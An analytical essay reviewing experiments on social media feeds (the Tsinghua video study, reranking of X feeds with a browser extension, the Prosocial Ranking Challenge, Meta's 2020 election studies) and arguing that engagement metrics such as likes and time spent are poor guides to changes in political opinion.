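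The small number of videos also limits what the average like rates can show. Du and colleagues found no significant difference between the two conditions, but there may still have been one. The final session produced about 460 viewings of videos about the figures. If participants liked a quarter of them, the like rates in the two conditions would have to differ by about eight percentage points to reach significance, even if every viewing were independent. Likes may have shifted in the same direction as ratings, but by too little for the experiment to detect.

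Viewing time was also a limited measure, because the forced first 30 seconds hid any wish to leave early and many viewings ran close to the full length. Du and colleagues report roughly ten viewings below 90% of a video's length for every nine above it, so close to half lasted at least 54 of the 60 seconds.

Participants also had little reason to press "like". They wore electrode caps and had been told to relax and avoid large movements. Nobody else would see their likes, and a like didn't affect which video came next. On a platform, people may like a post to support its author, to show friends what they think or to see more posts like it. Some of these motives are more closely related to opinion than a private tap in a laboratory is.

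Participants also did not choose what to watch, whereas some of the research that Du and colleagues criticise relies on the spread of people's clicks. A person who comes to despise Columbus might start to skip videos that praise him, search for critical ones or follow their makers. The experiment had no personalised feed, search or accounts to follow, so it could not test whether such behaviour reveals a change of opinion. Its negative result applies to a few likes and restricted viewing times for assigned videos.

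Du and colleagues acknowledge that they had few participants and that using their web page differed from everyday viewing. They do not discuss how the design may have favoured ratings over behaviour.

### Ratings have problems of their own

The comparison so far relies on ratings as the better guide to opinion. But giving a rating is also behaviour, and people have reasons to choose a number that doesn't match their opinion.

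Participants may guess the purpose of the study and give the answer they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who has seen six attacks on Columbus and is then asked to rate him may work out what the researchers expect. This is the most serious objection to the Tsinghua ratings, because a demand effect would produce the pattern the researchers found, with higher ratings after praise and lower ones after criticism.

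Du and colleagues tried to keep participants from guessing the study's purpose by including the distractors and putting the questions in random order. The daily checks could also direct attention elsewhere, as with the preprint's example, a question about the Hulk. But although the researchers left their full explanation until the end, participants had signed a consent form that, according to the preprint, "detailed the nature and purpose of the study". The first questionnaire had also named the ten figures, and all ten then appeared every day for six days. The researchers do not report in the preprint whether they asked participants afterwards what they thought the study was about, which would have been an easy check.

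A wish to be consistent would make the measured changes too small, because people who remember giving Newton a 4 may give him a 4 again even if they now think less of him. So it cannot explain why the ratings moved apart.

Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, should affect answers about Isaac Newton or Walter White less than answers about a political party or an ethnic group. Random assignment also helps, because if participants hesitate to praise a mafia boss, they should hesitate about equally in both conditions, so comparing the conditions removes most of the bias. The comparison cannot remove a bias that the videos create, for example by teaching viewers which opinion is respectable.

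A newer experiment compared ratings with a measure that is harder to adjust on purpose. Secară and Opre (2026), in *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News*, had Romanian students and other volunteers read one article a day for two weeks. They randomly assigned participants to articles that were favourable to dietary supplements, unfavourable to them, a mixture of the two, or about space exploration. Of the original 345 participants, 117 dropped out, leaving 228. As a cover story, the researchers said they wanted to know what kinds of people enjoy different kinds of articles.

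Secară and Opre measured explicit attitudes, the evaluations people can report, by asking how effective supplements are, how harmful they are, and whether the participant would recommend them to a loved one. They added the answers into an index on which higher numbers are more favourable.

For implicit attitudes, or automatic associations, they used the Implicit Association Test. Words such as "vitamins", "chair", "healthy" and "risky" appear one at a time, and the participant sorts them as quickly as possible with two keys. In some rounds supplements share a key with positive words, and in others with negative ones. The score is

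D = (mean time when supplements share a key with negative words − mean time when they share one with positive words) ÷ standard deviation of all the times

A person who automatically associates supplements with good things is slower in the first kind of round and gets a higher score.

| Articles | Explicit index, before → after | Implicit score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 190 → 206 | −0.08 → −0.15 |
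| Unfavourable | 202 → 148 | 0.00 → −0.09 |
| Mixed | 200 → 176 | −0.12 → −0.23 |
| Space exploration | 204 → 188 | −0.17 → −0.13 |

Explicit attitudes shifted in the direction of the articles, and the changes differed significantly between groups (p < 0.001). The difference in implicit scores was not significant (p = 0.08), and these scores fell slightly after both favourable and unfavourable articles.

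Secară and Opre conclude that negative articles had the strongest influence. But the explicit index also fell by 16 points in the group that read about space, though not significantly. Relative to this group's change, favourable articles raised the index by about 32 points and unfavourable ones lowered it by about 38, so the two effects were much closer in size. The apparent strength of criticism in the Tsinghua experiment could have a similar cause. If all ratings had fallen by 0.11 points regardless of the videos, equal effects of 0.28 points would have produced the observed rise of 0.17 and fall of 0.39. Ratings of unrelated items did not change significantly, but the experiment included no comparison figures that participants rated twice without seeing videos about them during the week.

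The Romanian experiment also recorded reading time, which did not differ significantly between the groups. It therefore could not have revealed that one group's stated opinion had risen and another's had fallen. Secară and Opre call total reading time a coarse measure of engagement, and participants had to finish each day's task to stay in the study. Even so, this is a second case, with about ten times as many people, in which time spent on one-sided content did not reflect a shift in ratings.

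The gap between explicit and implicit attitudes has at least two explanations. Participants may really have revised their judgment of supplements while their older associations stayed in place. Secară and Opre favour this explanation, since supplements are familiar and most people already associate them with health. Or participants may have reported what the articles seemed to call for, while the implicit test, which is harder to fake, did not show the same change. A cover story makes the second explanation less likely but does not exclude it, because participants could easily connect two weeks of articles about supplements with the questions about supplements that followed.

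The implicit test cannot show which of these explanations is right. Secară and Opre concede that it may miss short-term changes in attitudes to such a broad category, and a p-value of 0.08 does not rule out a small effect. A choice involving money would be more informative, such as one between a month's supply of vitamins and its price in cash. If people who had read the unfavourable articles took the cash more often, politeness towards the researchers would be a much less plausible explanation for their ratings.

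## Moving hostile political posts up or down on X

Participants in an experiment on X scrolled through their own feeds and liked whatever they wanted. This was much closer to ordinary use than the Tsinghua experiment, in which people watched assigned videos on a web page where a like had no consequences. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues described the X experiment in a 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. The journal Science published a revised version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

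The researchers recruited American adults through two survey companies between 7 July and 14 August 2024, during the presidential campaign. They accepted Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and whose feeds were at least 5% political. The 1,256 people who finished, about two thirds of them Democrats, received $20 each.

### How the extension reordered the feed

A browser extension is a small program that can alter web pages as they load. When a participant opened X's "For You" feed, X's server sent a batch of about 35 posts. The extension intercepted the batch before the browser displayed it, sent it to the researchers' server, and displayed the version that came back. The team had described this technique in a practical guide, *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), as a way to run experiments without a platform's cooperation. Rerouting the posts added about three seconds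 when the feed first opened in every group, so the delay can't explain differences between the groups.

On the server, a small language model first picked out the political posts. A larger one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each of them. Did the post express

- dislike of opposing partisans,
- support for undemocratic practices,
- support for partisan violence,
- support for undemocratic candidates,
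- opposition to cooperation between the parties,
- distrust of people in general,
- unwillingness to have contact with the other side, or
- a biased evaluation of political facts?

A post with at least four "yes" answers counted as expressing "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity" ("hostile" for short). Hostile posts made up about a tenth of the average feed before the researchers changed anything.

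The team ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved every hostile post down the treatment group's feed by

position × score × 10

places, where the score is the number of "yes" answers. The third post in a batch, with a score of 5, would drop 150 places. Half of the participants saw no more than 94 posts a day, so many would never have scrolled that far. The treatment group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group.

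In the second experiment, with 529 people, the extension added hostile posts. It chose them at random from the 100 most hostile posts that X had recommended in the past day to other participants of the same political leaning. It put one at a random position in roughly every 30 posts. The treatment group saw 23% more hostile posts than its control group. This was a much lighter intervention than the first experiment, adding about 11 posts per person per day rather than moving 85 down.

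Both experiments began with three days of unaltered feeds, which gave the researchers a baseline for each person. The altered feeds ran for the next seven days.

### Questions placed in the feed

Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party on a feeling thermometer before the ten days and again the day after. The extension also put questions in the feed, as posts with a yellow background and a slider from 0 to 100. Some asked how the participant felt about the opposing party "at the moment", and others asked how angry, sad, excited or calm the participant felt. Psychologists call this ecological momentary assessment. Participants answered about 13 questions of each type on average.

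Because of where the questions appeared in the feed, the answers combine an immediate reaction to one post with whatever effect had built up over the week. In the first experiment, the software chose a hostile post at random and put the question directly after the post's original position, so people in the control group had just scrolled past a hostile post and people in the treatment group had not. In the second experiment, the question came directly after the added post or, for the control group, after the place where the software would have added one. The survey on the following day is better evidence of an effect that lasts after people stop scrolling.

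### Warmth, anger and sadness

The preprint gives these differences between treatment and control, with 95% intervals, all on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
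| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. These results cover only half of affective polarization, because the final survey did not measure participants' warmth towards their own party.

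The intervals for the day after come close to zero, so either result alone would be rather weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, and the answers people gave in the feed show the same pattern.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the two shifts to 3 and 3.6 years of change in American partisan feeling, which implies a national trend of about 0.7 degrees a year. This comparison covers only the size of the shifts, not how long they last. The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello points out in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that the effects might fade or compound over time. Testing this would take longer trials, such as a larger one that ran for six months.

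Demand effects seem less of a worry here than in the Tsinghua experiment. When the researchers asked participants afterwards whether the extension had affected their experience, about 74% said they had noticed nothing, with little difference between the groups. A classifier trained to tell treatment from control by these comments did no better than guessing.

The changes in anger and sadness appeared only when people were asked in the feed. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on emotions in the final survey, and infer that the effects were probably short-lived. But that survey asked how often people had felt each emotion "while reading social media" during the past week, which was the week of the altered feed. If people had been less angry while scrolling, an accurate memory of that week should have reflected it, even if the effect faded quickly. The survey's coarse five-step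 scale, from "never" to "all the time", or poor recall may better explain the lack of a significant effect, and either would be a good reason to ask people while they scroll.

The results may not apply to other people. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), notes that the volunteers used X on the web rather than in the app and were willing to have their feeds altered. The campaign may also have made them more sensitive to hostile posts than they would be in a quieter year.

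### What happened to time, likes and reposts

The extension also logged behaviour. For the preprint's like rate, the researchers counted a post as shown only if it stayed on the screen for at least one second. They calculated each person's rate, averaged the rates across people, and did the same for reposts. The last column below shows the difference after they adjusted for each person's baseline and recruitment company. For the two rates, the difference is in percentage points.

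| Metric | Hostile posts | Control | Treatment | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per day | moved down | 46.8 | 42.2 | none given (p = 0.10) |
| | added | 44.4 | 41.3 | none given (p = 0.12) |
| Sessions per day | moved down | 1.53 | 1.49 | −0.04 (−0.13 to 0.05) |
| | added | 1.65 | 1.53 | −0.07 (−0.19 to 0.04) |
| Like rate | moved down | 4.96% | 4.15% | −0.29 (−1.0 to 0.4) |
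| | added | 4.48% | 5.46% | +0.14 (−0.9 to 1.2) |
| Repost rate | moved down | 0.74% | 0.46% | −0.06 (−0.2 to 0.1) |
| | added | 0.52% | 1.07% | +0.27 (−0.2 to 0.8) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The preprint also reports no significant differences in new posts and replies, but gives no figures for them. Even the doubling of the repost rate in the second experiment has a p-value of 0.83 in the unadjusted comparison. The test compares people's ranks, which a few very frequent reposters can leave almost unchanged even if they double the average.

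### Totals and rates

The preprint states that engagement did not change significantly, but news reports about the published paper seem to contradict this. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, participants shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* adds that they saw fewer posts overall but engaged with those at slightly higher rates. The published abstract no longer includes the preprint's statement about engagement.

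Much of the apparent conflict disappears once totals are separated from rates:

total likes = posts viewed × like rate

Someone who views 150 posts and likes 4% of them gives 6 likes. If the same person views 135 posts and likes 4.2% of them, the total falls to 5.7 although the rate has risen. The preprint reports rates for likes and reposts but not their totals, nor any effect on the number of posts viewed, so its results are compatible with a fall in total likes. It also reports that time fell by 4.6 minutes, or about 10%, though this was not significant. The data files that Piccardi and colleagues (2025) released with the published paper include both the totals and the effect on the number of posts viewed.

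The direction of the rates is harder to reconcile, since the like rate fell slightly in the preprint when hostile posts moved down. However, the preprint's interval extends to a rise of 0.4 points, so it is also consistent with a slight rise. The denominator may also have changed, because the released files define the like rate as a share of all posts viewed, whereas the preprint counted only posts that were on the screen for at least a second.

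Neither news report gives effect sizes or margins of error. People who saw fewer hostile posts probably used X a little less, liked fewer posts in total, and had little or no change in their like rate.

In the preprint, people who received extra hostile posts spent about 7% less time on X than their control group. This gives little support to ScienceBlog's view that angry content keeps people scrolling, which it based on the drop in use among people who were shown fewer hostile posts.

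### What the logs alone would have suggested

An analyst with only the preprint's engagement figures would have reported no detectable effect from either change to the feed. Trusting the average changes in time spent anyway would have been misleading, because time spent fell in both experiments while warmth rose in one and fell in the other.

The like and repost rates moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, so in a much larger trial they might have shown which group had received which feed. They would not have shown that one group had warmed towards its opponents, since boredom could also lower both rates. An analyst who saw only the lower totals from the published version would have judged the calmer feed a slightly worse product and seen no sign of its benefit.

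The preprint's baseline figures help explain why the like rate moved so little, even though hostile posts affected how people felt about the other party. Participants liked 4.6% of hostile posts, 5.2% of other political posts and 4.3% of non-political ones. Weighted by their share of the feed, the posts that were not hostile had a combined like rate of about 4.5%. Replacing nine tenths of the hostile posts with a typical mix of the others would therefore change the overall like rate by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, unless people also began to treat the remaining posts differently.

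### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge that a larger study might find differences in engagement, but say their data suggest that any effect would be small. That is fair for the number of sessions, where the interval in the first experiment runs from about 9% fewer to 3% more, but too strong for the like and repost rates. In the first experiment, the interval for the like rate runs from about 21% below the baseline of 4.73% to 8% above it. In the second, the repost rate could have more than doubled. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need to decide how large an effect would matter and then find an interval that excludes effects that large.

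The team had chosen its sample size to detect changes in warmth, but engagement is much noisier. Average time on X was 43.8 minutes a day but the median was 19.2, so a few heavy users strongly influenced the averages. A 10% fall in time spent would matter a great deal to a platform, but this experiment could not reliably distinguish it from chance.

The p-value for that fall in time spent was 0.10, compared with 0.035 for the change in warmth on the day after. These are on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold but not far apart, so the experiment doesn't show that removing hostile posts from view affects time spent less than it affects warmth.

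The design may also have kept engagement artificially steady. Participants had agreed to use X every day, and the researchers emailed them a reminder each evening and excluded anyone who loaded the feed fewer than ten times. Someone bored by the altered feed therefore had a reason to keep opening it until the ten days were over, so the number of sessions partly measured how well people followed instructions.

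*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer experiment, in which a browser extension hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Time spent, advertising impressions and other measures of engagement all fell. Hiding toxic content is a different treatment from moving hostile political posts down, so the two results need not match. But this experiment makes a real drop in engagement on X more plausible than the preprint's non-significant results suggest.

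## Five alternative rankings on three platforms

The experiment on X was too short and too small to show whether a calmer feed reduces engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger one. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 American adults to one of five alternative rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' own. A browser extension of the same kind altered people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included the presidential election.

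The project began as a competition. Research teams submitted rankings they expected to benefit society, and a panel of academics judged them. Three winners went into the experiment, and Stray and colleagues added two rankings of their own. About 2,700 people were assigned to the control group and about 1,400 to each ranking.

### What each ranking did

Several of the rankings favour "bridging" content, meaning posts that help people on opposing sides understand each other or find something in common.

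- Uprank Bridging reordered posts and comments by the average of six scores, for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The scores came from experimental classifiers built by Jigsaw, a unit of Google.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same six scores but subtracted others for insults, threats, stereotyping, moral outrage and similar qualities.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the posts in a feed. Many of the new posts were ones that a language model had judged ideologically surprising, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
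- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political or social issues with other such posts that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to find valuable and engaging.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varying politics, matched to topics the person already saw. They made up at most 15% of a person's daily posts.

The ranking that also moved toxic posts down used this formula:

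score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

"Persuasion" here covers manipulative rhetoric such as fearmongering and scapegoating. A heartfelt but angry post with scores of 0.6 for bridging, 0.4 for persuasion and 0.2 for toxicity gets an overall score of 0.3. A milder post with 0.4 for bridging and zero for the other two gets 0.4, so it ranks higher. Under both bridging rankings, the average post moved by about 30% of the length of its batch, or 15 places in a batch of 50.

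The bridging rankings started on 6 September. The other three started a month later on X and Reddit, and on 21 October on Facebook.

### How the team measured time and opinion

Every minute, the extension recorded whether Facebook, Reddit or X was the active page on the person's computer. It also recorded each time a new post came into view. The researchers combined the two records to calculate daily active time, following the method of Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues. The combined measure should exclude most of the time when a page was open but nobody was scrolling.

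They had also planned to report an engagement rate, the number of actions divided by the number of posts seen. A software fault spoiled the count of Facebook views before September, so they reported the total number of actions instead. That total combines likes, shares and every other recorded action.

For opinion, the team surveyed participants when they signed up, in the week before the election, and again in January before the inauguration. Their index of affective polarization averaged two gaps, one in warmth towards the two parties and one in how comfortable people felt having friends from each. They estimated the effect by a method called difference-in-differences:

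effect = (change in the treatment group) − (change in the control group)

Comparing changes removes lasting differences between people, along with anything that affected both groups equally, such as the election result.

### Polarization fell while time went both ways

Across the five rankings, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from just above zero to 0.05. The thermometer gap between the two parties, which averaged about 40 degrees, shrank by about 1.5 degrees.

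Active time fell by about 7% on Facebook (0.37 minutes a day) and about 11% on Reddit (0.2 minutes), but rose by about 11% on X (0.32 minutes). The changes in minutes are small because the averages include people who hardly used the platform.

An analyst at Facebook would have seen people use the feed less, and an analyst at X would have seen people use it more. Neither could have told from the direction of the change whether users had become more or less hostile to their opponents.

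Because the experiment altered all three platforms at once, time could still have tracked opinion if the new feeds reduced polarization on X but did nothing or increased it on Facebook and Reddit. The supplement contains some evidence against this. Among participants who had used X for no more than five minutes a week, polarization fell by the same 0.027 SD, although their time on X did not change significantly and their total time on the three platforms fell. Among those who had not used X at all, the estimated fall was only 0.015 SD, but this group was so small that the true effect could be anything from a larger fall to a small rise.

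Results by party support the same conclusion. Polarization fell by about 0.026 SD among Democrats and 0.032 SD among everyone else. Total active time on the three platforms hardly changed among Democrats and fell by 0.69 minutes a day among everyone else.

The paper presents its time figures as averages over all five rankings, but they are almost identical to the supplement's separate figures for the two bridging rankings. A plain average of the five estimates would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X.

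The statistical model is the likely cause. It takes people who enrolled on the same date and compares them on the same calendar day, at the same number of days from the start of their treatment. The control group's days were counted from September, when the bridging rankings began. Most people whose rankings began in October would therefore have had no match in the control group and contributed nothing to the estimate. The contrast between time and opinion still holds, because the bridging rankings together reduced polarization by an estimated 0.029 SD, though with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10.

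Nobody knows why time rose on X and fell elsewhere, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team acknowledges in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a blog post announcing the results. Some people may have moved from one platform to another, as Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found when they hid toxic posts.

Chance may have contributed too. Before the rankings began, treated participants spent 1.1 minutes a day more on Facebook than the control group and 0.9 minutes less on X. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both were larger than the effects the team later reported. A group that starts unusually high or low by chance tends to move back towards its usual level, which would produce the pattern on both platforms.

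The paper's title describes reducing polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". Total active time fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, with an interval ranging from a 5% fall to a slight rise. This supports the claim that any overall loss is small, but doesn't show that Facebook would lose nothing.

### Comparing the rankings

The table gives the supplement's estimates for each ranking. Active time is in minutes a day, and actions are the daily total on all three platforms. An asterisk marks a result with p < 0.05.

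| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | +0.05 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* | +0.19 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 | +0.64* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 | −0.55* |
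| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.08 |

A platform that chose its ranking by the number of likes and other actions would have picked Challenging Stereotypes, which had no significant effect on polarization. Add News had the largest estimated fall in polarization but barely changed the number of actions, so an analyst looking only at action counts would have had no reason to examine it further.

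Rankings that reduced polarization more tended to be the ones where users spent more time on X but less time on Facebook. Much of this pattern comes from one ranking, Diverse Approval, and five rankings are too few to establish a correlation in either direction. The polarization estimates are also very uncertain. Each has a standard error of nearly 0.02 SD, while the largest and smallest estimates differ by only 0.033 SD, and the team says it lacks the statistical power to tell the rankings apart.

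Readers can easily forget that uncertainty when only some results are marked as statistically significant. Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility*, an entry in a library of design ideas for platforms, describes the evidence for Uprank Bridging as "a single null result". It suggests that promoting civil posts may not be enough unless a platform also demotes hostile ones. This may be right, but the experiment doesn't show it, because the results for the two bridging rankings do not differ significantly from each other.

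On X, the ranking that moved toxic posts down also increased time spent, so less toxicity does not always mean less time on a platform. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic content reduced time spent. The results may differ because the newer ranking hid nothing and moved friendlier posts up.

### Why a satisfaction survey cannot replace an opinion survey

If likes and minutes are poor guides to opinion, a platform might ask its users how they find the feed. Stray and colleagues did this with four questions from the Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023), a survey by the University of Southern California that tracks Americans' experiences on social media. For each platform, participants said whether in the past two weeks they had

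- learned something useful or important,
- experienced a meaningful connection with others,
- witnessed or experienced something that affected them negatively, or
- come across content they considered bad for the world.

The combined index fell by 0.038 SD, so reported experience got worse while polarization improved. The statistical evidence is stronger for the fall in the index (p ≈ 0.002) than for the change in polarization (p ≈ 0.02). The paper's abstract describes the fall as an increase in negative experiences, but the index could equally have fallen because there were fewer good ones.

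A satisfaction survey measures users' views of the product, such as whether the feed was useful, pleasant or upsetting. Measuring their views of the people and causes that appear in the feed requires an opinion survey. The Neely questions are broader than most satisfaction surveys because they include harm to the world, but they still concern what happened on the platform. None of them covers how the participant feels about Republicans or Democrats. Under Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility, answers about one target should only weakly predict attitudes towards another.

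Someone who already dislikes the other party might enjoy a feed full of stories about its stupidity and come to dislike the party more. News about the other side might be dull and still make its supporters seem more reasonable. The team suggests something like this for Add News, and notes that it couldn't test and refine the rankings with users beforehand. Challenging Stereotypes may also have replaced posts that people valued with posts from strangers.

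The "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" rankings had almost the same estimated effect on polarization, but only "Add News" significantly worsened reported experience, so a platform could not simply treat dissatisfaction as a good sign. Calmer feeds also need not be less enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) reports that in an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, a ranking that reduced the influence of extreme users cut exposure to toxic content, and people still enjoyed the platform.

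A platform has good reason to ask about bad experiences, because they matter in their own right. But a team that relied on this index alone would have rejected Add News without learning that it was one of the two rankings with a significant fall in polarization.

### How firm is the fall in polarization?

The overall effect is small, and the evidence for it is not very strong. On the thermometer alone, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 3 degrees to a rise of less than a tenth of a degree, so the estimated fall of 1.5 degrees is not significant at the usual threshold. Only the index that includes the questions about friends is significant at that level. The experiment also had ten primary outcomes, by the original plan's count. A strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The result for experience meets that standard, but the result for polarization does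 not.

The estimates for all five rankings point towards less polarization, which Stray and colleagues take as a sign that a range of approaches might work. The agreement between the estimates is weaker support than it seems, because all five rankings were compared with the same control group. If that group became slightly more polarized by chance, every ranking would appear to have helped.

The gap also seems to have narrowed because participants became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, though neither change was significant alone. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-degree fall with the 2.1-degree change in the earlier experiment on X, but that experiment measured only warmth towards the other party. On that measure, their effect would probably be less than 1.5 degrees.

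The results also don't show how the effect developed over time, because the main estimate combines the survey before the election with the one in January. When participants answered the earlier survey, three of the rankings had been running on Facebook for only one or two weeks. Stray and colleagues argue that people adjust to a new ranking within about three months, so the experiment probably captured lasting effects. Separate estimates for November and January would test that better.

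Answers to questions placed in the feed showed no significant effects here, although such questions had produced clear results in the earlier experiment on X. Each question received only about 1,600 to 2,700 answers over the whole period, so the estimates were imprecise.

The extension worked only in Chrome on a computer. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, but the extension didn't change what they saw on their phones. This probably made the effect on opinion smaller. It also makes active time harder to interpret, since someone who moved from a laptop to a phone would appear to have used the platform less.

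The team expects larger effects if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because less polarized users might share less polarizing posts and writers might adapt to what the ranking rewards. This is plausible but untested. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that MySky, a Bluesky feed that favours constructive posts and is linked to Stray's work, had more than 60,000 users by the end of August 2026. Those users chose the feed, so comparing their opinions with other people's would not reveal its effect.

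### The people who stopped answering

People stop answering surveys, a problem that automatic logs largely avoid. In its preregistered plan, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the team expected about 15,000 participants and at most 12,000 answers to the final survey. In practice, 16,823 people completed the first survey, 5,700 the one before the election and 3,739 the last.

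Much of this loss cannot have biased the comparison between rankings, because more than 7,000 people removed the extension within a week, and nobody's feed changed until at least two weeks after they signed up. The researchers attribute these removals to confusion about when they would pay participants. Some later losses came from a fault in the code. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, only a third of users received emails about the pre-election survey until the day before the election.

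Participants dropping out after the rankings began is more worrying. If a new feed drove away the people it made angrier, those who remained would look less polarized even if the feed had made nobody less polarized.

Stray and colleagues reply that dropout did not differ between the groups. Among the 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week, 53.4% of the control group answered at least one later survey, and the rate among treated participants was 0.3 percentage points higher. Response rates for individual rankings ranged from 1.6 points below the control group's to 2.2 points above it, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers also predicted each person's chance of answering from characteristics such as education, party and earlier polarization. People with a high predicted chance were about as likely to answer in the treatment groups as in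 the control group. The effect on polarization hardly changed when the researchers required people to keep the extension for two days or two weeks instead of one week.

These are good checks, but equal dropout rates do not guarantee that the same kinds of people dropped out of both groups. Suppose each group has 100 people. Whatever their feed, half will warm to the other party by 2 degrees over the autumn and half will cool by 2. In the control group, 25 of each kind answer the final survey, so the average change is zero. In the treatment group, the new posts irritate the people who are cooling, so only 20 of them answer, along with 30 of those who are warming. Half of each group has answered, but the treatment group appears to have warmed by 0.4 degrees.

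The researchers' prediction from earlier characteristics would detect this only if those characteristics indicated whose feelings were about to cool. A large bias seems unlikely because the response rates were so similar, but with an effect of 1.5 degrees, even a half-degree bias would matter.

Dropout also means that the time and opinion results come from partly different groups of people. The extension recorded the behaviour of everyone who kept it installed, whether or not they answered another survey. The opinion estimates depend on the roughly 5,000 people who answered at least twice, because the method compares each person's answers over time. A stricter comparison would recalculate the effects on active time for those 5,000 alone.

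## Facebook, Instagram and YouTube: behaviour changed and measured opinion did not

On X and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, researchers produced small changes in opinion that engagement figures did not reliably reveal. Engagement can also change when measured opinion barely does. When researchers altered Facebook and Instagram feeds in 2020, and when another team built its own version of YouTube, people changed what they clicked or how long they stayed, but surveys found little or no change in their political opinions. Anyone who inferred a change in opinion from that behaviour would have reported an effect that the surveys did not detect.

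### Three altered feeds in the 2020 election

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with 17 academics on a set of experiments around the 2020 American presidential election. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), a statement from the lead author's university, the academics had the final say over the papers, and Meta could reject their designs only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence (quoted in Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023).

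Participants accepted an invitation at the top of their feeds and agreed to answer up to five surveys. Their feeds changed for three months, from 24 September to 23 December. The results apply to the platforms as they were that autumn, when most of Facebook's feed came from friends, groups and Pages (the public profiles of organisations and celebrities) that the user already followed.

In one experiment, with about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, the treatment group received a chronological feed. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that people who kept Facebook's algorithmic feed spent 73% more time there each day than the average American monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore reduced time on Facebook by about 21% (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79).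 Iyer's primer gives the reduction as 73%, apparently by misreading the first of these figures. People with chronological feeds also liked, commented and reshared less, and spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

What they saw on Facebook also changed, with the share of content from untrustworthy sources rising by more than two thirds and the share of uncivil content falling by almost half. Yet the surveys found no significant change in affective polarization, polarization over political issues, knowledge of the news or political participation.

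A second experiment removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of about 23,000 Facebook users. Time on Facebook fell by about 5%, from 73% above the average user's to 64% above. Clicks and reactions also fell, and people saw much less political news. The surveys again found no significant change in polarization or other political attitudes.

Participants without reshares did, however, know less about the news, although *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) notes some uncertainty about whether this would hold for all users. Andrew Guess, who led both experiments, explains that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. The drop in engagement did not indicate how much knowledge people lost. Removing reshares cut time spent by 5% and measurably reduced knowledge, while the other experiment cut time spent by 21% with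 no measurable loss of knowledge.

### Fewer posts from the user's own side

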